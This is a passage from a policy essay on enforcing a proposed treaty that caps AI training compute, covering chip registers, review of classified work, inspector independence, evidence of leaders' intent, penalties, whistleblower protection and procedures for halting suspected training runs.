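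The AI draft's general duty resembles the one in the biological convention, but its numerical limits leave less to interpretation. It would also presume that unauthorised development above those limits was aimed at superintelligence, so a violator could not defend itself by claiming a harmless purpose. The draft could usefully adopt the chemical convention's explicit requirement that each state extend its criminal law to its nationals abroad. Otherwise, an engineer could move to a country outside the treaty and do prohibited work there without breaking any law.

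### Licences, penalties and chip registers

A licensing law would forbid anyone to operate more than 16 H100s, or to start a run above 10^22 FLOP, without permission. Its main advantage is that prosecutors could convict an unlicensed operator by showing that it had the chips, without reconstructing what it had trained. But the threshold is so low that the law would cover many universities and ordinary businesses. A team of 36, the size of the EU unit that evaluates models, could make about 800 visits a year if its members worked in pairs and spent a week at each site. Regulators would therefore have to concentrate on the largest clusters and inspect a random sample of the others.

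Criminal penalties would reach the people who make the decisions, but two problems from earlier cases could make them ineffective. Japanese prosecutors ran out of time to charge anyone over Toshiba Machine's nine-axis machines, so the time limit for prosecuting an AI offence should start when the offence is discovered. An official who relied on an agency's lawyers may also be impossible to convict. A legislature could solve this by legally protecting only officials who obtained an opinion from a body outside the agency.

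Secrecy can also block a trial, as it helped to do in Captain Lohmann's case. The United States has partly dealt with this since 1980 by letting judges approve unclassified summaries in place of secret documents. A government could still drop a case to protect the programme, but it would be harder to claim that it had no choice.

Licences and penalties depend on finding the chips, which requires a register of each chip's owner and location. The register should include chips at classified sites, if necessary in a secret section that only a few auditors can read. Suppose manufacturers have delivered a million chips to a country. The public section lists 930,000, the secret section lists 65,000, and inspectors have confirmed that 4,000 were destroyed. The auditors then know that 1,000 are missing, without learning what any agency does with its chips.

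An agency could get around this by buying chips through a front company that entered them in the public register as its own. Auditors would have to visit a sample of owners, because a register that nobody checks may be of little use, as Britain's register of company owners showed.

### Reviewing secret AI work

A register would not show what an agency did with the chips it had declared. To find that out, a government needs reviewers from outside the agency who can see its classified work.

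The US Defense Department has something similar for arms control. Its compliance review groups consider whether planned activities comply with particular treaties, and officials must seek clearance before starting anything that raises a reasonable doubt. This is the right time for a review, whereas the White House reviewed the CIA's replica bomb too late to stop the project easily. But the reviewers work for the department whose programmes they judge, and officials decide for themselves whether an activity raises a doubt.

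An AI treaty would justify stronger review from outside the agencies. Every classified training run above a low threshold would need the reviewers' approval, whatever its purpose. The reviewers could read the code, compare electricity use with the approved jobs and visit without notice.

Compartmentation would be the hardest obstacle, because reviewers cannot ask about a programme they have never heard of. The law could entitle reviewers to a list of every compartment, but an agency might leave one out. Reviewers would do better to start from the chips, the electricity bills and the budget, and ask the agency to explain each large item, because a laboratory can conceal a cluster's purpose more easily than the power it uses.

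The review team should be small, because agencies would fairly object that every additional person with access is another possible leak. But that risk does not justify letting an agency review itself, since it already trusts outside contractors with some of its secrets.

### Who inspects the inspectors

Reviewers can become too close to the people they review, or be bad at their job. Lohmann chose his own auditor, and Chinese local governments appear to have bought off the firms that ran their pollution monitors. The reviewed agency should therefore have no say in who its reviewers are, what they earn or where they work next. Rotating reviewers regularly would also help, though few people may understand both AI training and secret programmes.

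Governments can test inspectors by planting violations for them to find. In 2015 American news organisations reported that undercover testers had carried mock explosives or weapons past airport screeners in 67 of 70 attempts. Nobody could have learned this failure rate from ordinary statistics, which include only what screeners catch. An AI regulator could likewise have a data centre run an undeclared but harmless job and see whether the inspectors notice.

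A second inspectorate would help only if it had its own information. If two teams work independently and each has a 60% chance of finding a hidden run, the chance that at least one finds it is 1 − 0.4^2, or 84%. If both rely on the same briefing from the agency, they will tend to miss the same runs, and the chance could stay close to 60%. One team might therefore work from chip and power records while the other interviews staff and handles reports from insiders.

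In a democracy, one team could report to the head of government and the other to a parliamentary committee that included the opposition. China has no comparable opposition, but a party inspection team that reported directly to the top leadership could still be independent of the army or a provincial government. Such a team could find violations that the leaders did not know about, but it would not protect against violations they wanted.

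The same weakness can exist in a democracy. The commission that the German cabinet set up after the Lohmann affair kept the navy's officers under control while the treaty violations continued. An AI treaty should therefore require domestic reviewers to report breaches to the international technical body as well as to their own government, and protect them when they do. Many governments would resist this duty. If they refused, foreign inspectors would have to provide the outside check, and they would have the least access to the classified sites where it is most needed.

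## How other parties can tell what happened, and how they should respond

When foreign inspectors or spies discover a prohibited training run, the host government may say it did not know. South Korea's government said so about its institute's uranium, and it may have been telling the truth. But a government that had ordered the run would say the same, so the other parties can learn very little from the denial. They need evidence that an honest government could supply more easily than a guilty one.

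### Evidence of what the leaders knew

| Evidence | What would suggest that leaders did not approve | Why it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Funding | The violator disguised the spending in its own accounts | Leaders can hand over a secret fund and ask no questions |
| State facilities | The violator used a private site and bought its own chips | A state laboratory works in state facilities with or without permission |
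| Speed of disclosure | The government reports the run before anyone asks | It may expect inspectors to find the run anyway |
| Access for inspectors | Inspectors can enter at once, copy records and question staff alone | An honest government may have unrelated secrets to protect |
| Prosecution | The people in charge face a public trial | A guilty government can punish a scapegoat |
| Repetition | The same body does not offend again | The body may only have become better at hiding |

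A public trial is probably the hardest of these for a guilty government to fake, because a defendant who had acted on orders would have a strong reason to say so. President Musharraf avoided the risk of such testimony when he pardoned A. Q. Khan. A trial is weaker evidence where the leadership controls the courts or can hold the hearing in secret.

Disclosure should be quick and complete, though an honest government may not manage both. According to the Arms Control Association, South Korea reported the laser experiments in August 2004 but did not disclose another enrichment experiment, from 1979–81, until October. Officials could have been hiding the older work or still finding out about it.

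If each of 20 bodies has a 3% risk of violating the treaty each year, as assumed earlier, even a government that never cheats could expect about three violations in five years. A second violation by a different agency is therefore weak evidence against the leaders. A second violation by the same agency, after the leaders had promised to stop it, would be much stronger evidence that they were at least tolerating the violations.

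Most of this evidence is better for identifying breaches that leaders ordered than for showing whether leaders did not know about a breach or chose to ignore it. To distinguish these two cases, investigators need dated records of who told whom, like the chronology that the West German government gave parliament about the Libyan gas factory, or witnesses who took part in the conversations.

### How far the evidence should change an estimate

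Bayes' rule is a way to calculate how much evidence should change an estimate. Suppose, using invented figures, that another party is initially 60% sure that the leaders ordered a breach, and believes that governments grant inspectors full access in 20% of ordered cases and 80% of unauthorised ones.

In 100 such cases, leaders would have ordered 60 of the breaches, and the government would grant access in 12 of those. The other 40 would be unauthorised, and the government would grant access in 32. Leaders would therefore have ordered 12 of the 44 breaches where the government granted access. Granting access would lower the probability that leaders ordered the breach from 60% to about 27%.

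Guilty governments can learn from this. If they start granting access in 60% of cases, access will follow 36 ordered breaches and 32 unauthorised ones, and the estimated probability that a breach was ordered, given access, will fall only to about 53%.

| How often guilty governments grant access | Estimate after access | Estimate after refusal |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 27% | 86% |
| 60% | 53% | 75% |
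| 80% | 60% | 60% |

In the last row, guilty and innocent governments behave alike, so whether a government grants access doesn't help tell them apart. Inspectors can still find useful evidence once inside. Unannounced visits, original records and private interviews with staff are harder for a guilty government to allow than a guided tour, so a government's willingness to allow them should remain informative for longer.

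Further evidence can lower the estimate again. If the laboratory's director faces a public trial in 15% of ordered cases and 60% of unauthorised ones, a trial would lower the estimate from 53% to about 22%. This calculation treats the two pieces of evidence as independent, which probably overstates the effect of the trial, because a government willing to stage an inspection may also be willing to stage a trial.

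The starting estimate also matters. Using the original rates, a rival's intelligence service that started at 90% would still be at 69% after the government granted access, while a friendly government that started at 30% would be at 10%. Both would have reasoned correctly from the same evidence. Even a low estimate may justify punishment. If letting off a guilty government is three times as harmful as punishing an innocent one, the other parties should punish whenever the estimate is above 25%, so at 27% they would punish a government that was probably innocent.

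### Help or penalties

Political scientists disagree about why states break treaties. *On Compliance* (Chayes and Chayes, 1993) argued that a state may break a treaty because the text is ambiguous, because it lacks the means to carry it out, or because it needs more time, and that often the government has not made a calculated decision to cheat. On this view, which scholars call managerial, the other parties should mostly clarify the rules and help the state comply. They should also accept some non-compliance, as long as it does not threaten the treaty's purpose.

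Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, agreed that governments generally complied with treaties, with little enforcement. But they thought this was largely because the treaties required little more than governments would have done anyway. A "deep" treaty requires much more, which makes cheating more rewarding, so it needs penalties. A ban on training frontier models would be very deep, because it would stop some of the world's richest companies from doing what they most want to do.

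Some breaches do not fit the managerial explanations well. The 1999 Gothenburg Protocol on air pollution was clearly worded and gave its parties enough time to comply, and countries with more political capacity complied no better than the rest.

Neither theory fully fits an unauthorised violation, because the government and the violator may break the limit for different reasons. A government that cannot control its intelligence agency lacks capacity, as Chayes and Chayes would expect, and other parties could help it by sharing detection methods, training its inspectors or passing on tips. But the agency may have weighed the odds and chosen to cheat, so it needs to fear punishment. China's campaign against CFC-11 combined help with punishment, as foreign scientists provided measurements and the Chinese government imposed penalties.

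Penalties on a state can affect a disobedient agency only through the agency's government. They work if they make leaders monitor more closely or punish violators more reliably, which would raise p or s in the earlier condition. If leaders have already done what they can, a heavier penalty doesn't help them comply and gives them another reason to hide the next breach. Other parties should therefore base penalties on what leaders control: whether they passed proper laws, investigated warnings, reported the breach and let inspectors in.

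If a treaty is ambiguous, the parties should clarify it, but clarity may not be enough. The treaty on conventional forces was clear about the Soviet navy's tanks, yet the General Staff gave way only after the other signatories had imposed a mild penalty of sorts by refusing for months to ratify.

The two schools differ most over how much cheating a treaty can survive. Chayes and Chayes expected treaties to keep working with an acceptable level of cheating. Scher and colleagues want to prevent even one project from reaching superintelligence, but that goal may not require strict enforcement against every violation. A training run slightly above their limit might add nothing to existing AI capabilities, so parties could respond with help and closer monitoring, and keep severe penalties for much larger runs or for governments that lie.

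### The argument over South Korea

The IAEA's treatment of South Korea in 2004 is the best-known test of leniency towards a breach that leaders said they had not approved. The Board of Governors expressed "serious concern" but did not formally find the country in non-compliance. The IAEA has to report any such finding to the UN Security Council, as the Arms Control Association notes, so the Board could not have made one without escalating the case.

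Pierre Goldschmidt, who ran the IAEA's safeguards department during the investigation, later argued that the Board should have found South Korea in breach. He held that secret enrichment and plutonium separation were breaches however small the amounts, and that by declining to say so the Board set a precedent other states could use. His criticism applies especially to unauthorised violations, because South Korea had a duty to report the experiments no matter who had ordered them.

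The Board's decision can be defended on the grounds that the quantities were tiny, the experiments seemed to have ended and the government had come forward. Harsh treatment might have discouraged the next government from disclosing a breach. The Board also had to judge how serious the breach was, and a laboratory experiment is much less alarming than a secret enrichment plant.

These are good reasons to penalise a breach lightly, but not to avoid naming it. In March 2004, only months earlier, the Board had named a breach and still been lenient. Libya had just given up a secret nuclear weapons programme, and the Board found it in non-compliance but praised its cooperation and reported the matter to the Security Council for information only. South Korea might have thought a similar finding unfair, because Libya's programme was far more serious and Libya's leaders had ordered it. The Board could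 have softened the finding by adding that it had no proof of official approval.

Negotiators of an AI treaty could avoid this dilemma by separating the finding from the penalty. Inspectors would state whether a run exceeded the limit, which is a question of fact. The parties would then decide how much the government was to blame and what penalty it should face.

### Credit for reporting a breach

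Prosecutors have a similar problem with companies, which often know about their own crimes long before the police do. *Trumping Recidivism* (Oded, 2018) describes American instructions for deciding whether to charge a company. Prosecutors should consider whether it reported itself, cooperated with the investigation and put things right. Since 2017, the Justice Department has presumed in foreign bribery cases that it will not prosecute a company that does all three, unless there are aggravating circumstances such as repeated offences. The company still has to give up its profits from the crime.

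Laufer (2017) is sceptical of this kind of bargain. He argues that the government never really meant to share the work of controlling crime fairly, and that no body of research supported the official prescriptions for good corporate behaviour. A company can learn to put on a show of remorse and diligence, much as a government can learn to admit inspectors.

A treaty could still borrow the idea of lighter penalties for confession, because without them leaders would have no reason to confess. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, a government that discovers a prohibited run must report and halt it, but the list of possible penalties does not distinguish between reported and hidden runs. The earlier comparison of leaders' options assumed a 20% chance of exposure and a loss of 100 if others exposed a hidden breach, so disclosure was better than secret shutdown only if the loss from disclosing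 was below 20. If better monitoring raised the chance of exposure to 50%, disclosure would be better even with a loss of almost 50. The reduction in penalties for confession can therefore shrink as detection improves.

Three conditions would make the discount harder to exploit. The government should lose the model, as a company loses its profits, so that it could not finish a run, confess and keep the result. It should get less credit for each further breach by the same body. And the deadline should depend on something outsiders can see, such as the first question from a foreign government or inspector, because outsiders cannot easily find out when a minister first heard of the run.

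### Inspections that nobody has to request

A challenge inspection could settle many of these questions, but governments are reluctant to ask for one. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a requested inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the Executive Council vote to stop it within 12 hours, yet no government has ever made a request. A request amounts to a public accusation, and the accuser may have to reveal secret sources or may be embarrassed if inspectors find nothing.

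The AI draft is weaker at the start of the process, because the United States or China could veto an inspection on its own territory, but stronger once an inspection is approved. The host then has only 24 hours to let inspectors in, and during that time officials from another party may watch the site and search people and vehicles that leave it. Both the inspected party and the party that requested the inspection must approve the inspectors, and each country can face at most 20 inspections a year.

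In *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari use a database of 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties to argue that states do not invoke challenge inspections when the violator has a powerful patron. They propose that unusual computing activity should trigger an inspection automatically, so that no state has to make an accusation. They also favour inspectors who work for an international organisation, because a neutral body's findings are harder to dismiss as political.

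Automatic triggers suit unauthorised violations particularly well. A government that knows nothing about a run has no reason to resent an automatic alert as an accusation, and may first learn from it what its own agency is doing. Leaders would also find it harder to claim ignorance afterwards, because the treaty body would have a record of when it sent the alert and to whom.

False alarms could overwhelm the system, though. A country with 2,000 monitored clusters, each with a 1% chance of a false alarm in a year, would have about 20 false alarms a year, enough to use up the draft's whole allowance. If one cluster was breaking the limit and the monitors had an 80% chance of detecting it, fewer than one alarm in 20 would be genuine. Inspectors would need to start with a simpler check, such as asking the operator to explain the job or repeating part of it on trusted machines, and visit only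 if that didn't resolve the alarm. The triggers would also miss hidden clusters, which have no monitors.

### Protecting insiders

Insiders can report clusters that monitors miss, and they may know who gave the order. The draft protects employees, contractors, suppliers and public officials who report violations, as well as relatives at risk. Governments would have to prevent dismissal, blacklisting, prosecution and other retaliation, and confidentiality agreements that forbid such reports would have no force. Insiders could report anonymously to the international technical body, and governments would offer them asylum. Mistreating an insider would itself violate the agreement.

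Two of these protections may be hard to deliver. The technical body must protect an insider's identity, but a later paragraph of the same article requires it to pass everything it receives to the United States and China without filtering. Read literally, that would send an American engineer's report about an American agency to the US government. The drafters should make an explicit exception for names and anything that could reveal them. Asylum is difficult because an engineer who reports a secret American run and then moves to China will look like a spy to many Americans. Scher and colleagues similarly note that governments might see payments for information as paying their citizens to defect.

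Whistleblowers have much less protection today. In 2024 the OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million in shares by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company, which backed down after press coverage. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, point out that ordinary American whistleblower laws protect people who report violations of the law, but many of the risks that worry AI employees are not illegal. A treaty would close part of this gap by making training above the limit illegal. California's SB 53 protects some insiders, but late amendments narrowed who qualifies, according to Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*. The law's main protections are for employees whose job is to assess or manage serious risks, so a technician who installed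 chips in an undeclared room might not be covered.

### The OpenAI dismissals

A dispute at OpenAI in October 2026 shows how hard it is to prove retaliation. The company dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak and Balesni had worked on its investigation of the Hugging Face hack, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR, the outside organisation OpenAI had asked to examine the incident.

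OpenAI said that the three researchers had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information. In a statement, it said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). The company alleged a pattern of misconduct but gave no specifics, and it did not link the dismissals to METR or the hack (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). OpenAI told NPR that the violations went beyond work with an outside evaluator. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) also quotes an internal memo in which a research leader agreed with the researchers' recommendations and wrote, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns."

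In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, the researchers Korbak, Wang and Balesni deny leaking information to the press about new models that are harder to monitor. They write that the company was still developing its policies during the Hugging Face investigation and that Korbak tried to follow the policies as they were at the time. Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping models open to monitoring. He says senior people knew this and that he removed sensitive details before sharing documents. Wang had permission to read an executive's email for recruiting and asked the IT department to end her access when she no longer needed it. She says she later opened a sensitive message by accident and reported it within minutes.

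Korbak said OpenAI told him, only verbally, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. Balesni called the dismissals a pretext. METR declined to comment to NPR.

The public evidence does not settle who is right. A company might well cite sensitive information whether its employees had really mishandled it or it had dismissed them for working too closely with outsiders. OpenAI may have legal reasons to withhold details about individuals, but outsiders would need those details to believe it. By their account, the three were doing their jobs with people the company had invited in. They had not been reporting a secret training run.

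The effect on other employees does not depend on the true reason. Korbak and colleagues worry that people they used to work with are now afraid to speak. If fear halved each person's 1% chance of reporting a violation in the earlier example, the chance of at least one report would fall from 94% to 76% where 287 people knew, and from 26% to 14% where 30 did. A small project would benefit most proportionally, because it has few witnesses.

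Treaty drafters could set out in advance what employees may tell inspectors, so that a company could not treat an authorised conversation as a leak. They could also require an employer who dismisses someone in regular contact with inspectors to give written reasons to an independent reviewer with access to the confidential evidence. This would also protect the company, since an employee who sold secrets could not escape dismissal by claiming to be a whistleblower.

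### Stopping a run before settling who is to blame

Establishing intent can take years. The IAEA reported to its Board seven years after taking its first plutonium samples in South Korea, and the report still left open who had authorised the laser experiments. A training run of 10^24 FLOP takes three days on 10,000 H100s. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues allows five days to answer a complaint, half the Chemical Weapons Convention's limit, and they thought even that might be too long. Inspectors could then wait another 24 hours for access, so the process would take up to six days even if the Executive Council agreed at once. By then the run would be over, and staff could have copied the model.

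The accused government may also have no reliable answer after five days. Its ministers will ask the agency, which may lie to them. If they repeat the lie in good faith, their denial will later look like a cover-up. Other parties should accept "we do not know yet" as a first answer, provided that the government has already stopped the machines and let inspectors in.

A run can be stopped without knowing who ordered it. The draft already provides for this in part. If inspectors cannot establish that a cluster is doing only permitted work, its operator must switch it off, whoever is at fault, and inspectors then check that it stays off. Checking that a cluster is off is much easier than working out what a running one is computing. The draft also allows for chips that the Executive Council could disable remotely. *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (Wagman, 2026) applies similar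 reasoning to lawful development. The two countries would agree in advance on warning signs, such as an unusual jump in computing, and specified work would slow or pause when one appeared. The aim is to make cheating detectable, and damaging enough to the cheater, that governments prefer to comply without having to trust each other.

The response could then escalate as the parties learn more.

| When | Response | What the other parties must know first |
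|---|---|---|
| At once | The host government switches off the cluster and preserves its records | There may be a prohibited run |
| Within a day | Inspectors enter and seal any copies of the model | The same |
| Within weeks | The government deletes the model, and the violator's other sites face closer monitoring | The run exceeded the limit |
| Within months | The government pays a penalty, reduced if it reported the run itself | Whether leaders ordered, tolerated or carelessly allowed the run |
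| After a repeated or ordered breach | The state gives up chips or loses special treatment for its classified sites | A pattern, or good evidence of an order |

Inspectors should seal the model as evidence before anyone deletes it. Its abilities and training records could show what the laboratory was trying to build. In 1975 the CIA kept its shellfish toxin for a similar reason, on the Senate's instructions. But a sealed model is still dangerous if somebody steals it, so the parties should set a date for destroying it.

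At $3 per chip-hour, mistakenly halting a cluster of 1,000 chips for a week would cost about $500,000, which a treaty fund could repay. Halting 100,000 chips would cost about $50 million and disrupt everyone who used the services running on them. A rival could also raise false alarms to slow a competitor. For large data centres, inspectors might stop only the suspicious job or a section of the building, and a party that repeatedly raised baseless alarms could be made to pay.

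The draft's vetoes are a more serious obstacle. Each member of the Executive Council can overrule the technical body, so the United States or China could cancel an order to switch off its own cluster. In an emergency, the draft lets the body's director change the limits immediately, for thirty days. A similar rule for suspected runs could make the halt take effect at once and deny a veto to the country where the cluster is located.

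The draft treaty leaves a dangerous gap between mild and drastic responses. The Council can order more monitoring, take away hardware or call for economic sanctions, but it decides by consensus, so either of its two founding members can block action against itself. A single state, however, may take "protective actions" on credible evidence, including sabotage, seizure of chips and military strikes. These are meant as a last resort, but the state can skip the milder steps in an emergency, and the Council reviews the action only afterwards. The target may be a company rather than a government, so a state could in principle strike one data centre without accusing the country's leaders. Under the draft, the country that was struck is supposed not to treat this as provocation. That would be hard for a nuclear power to accept, since its leaders may have learned of the training run only that week.
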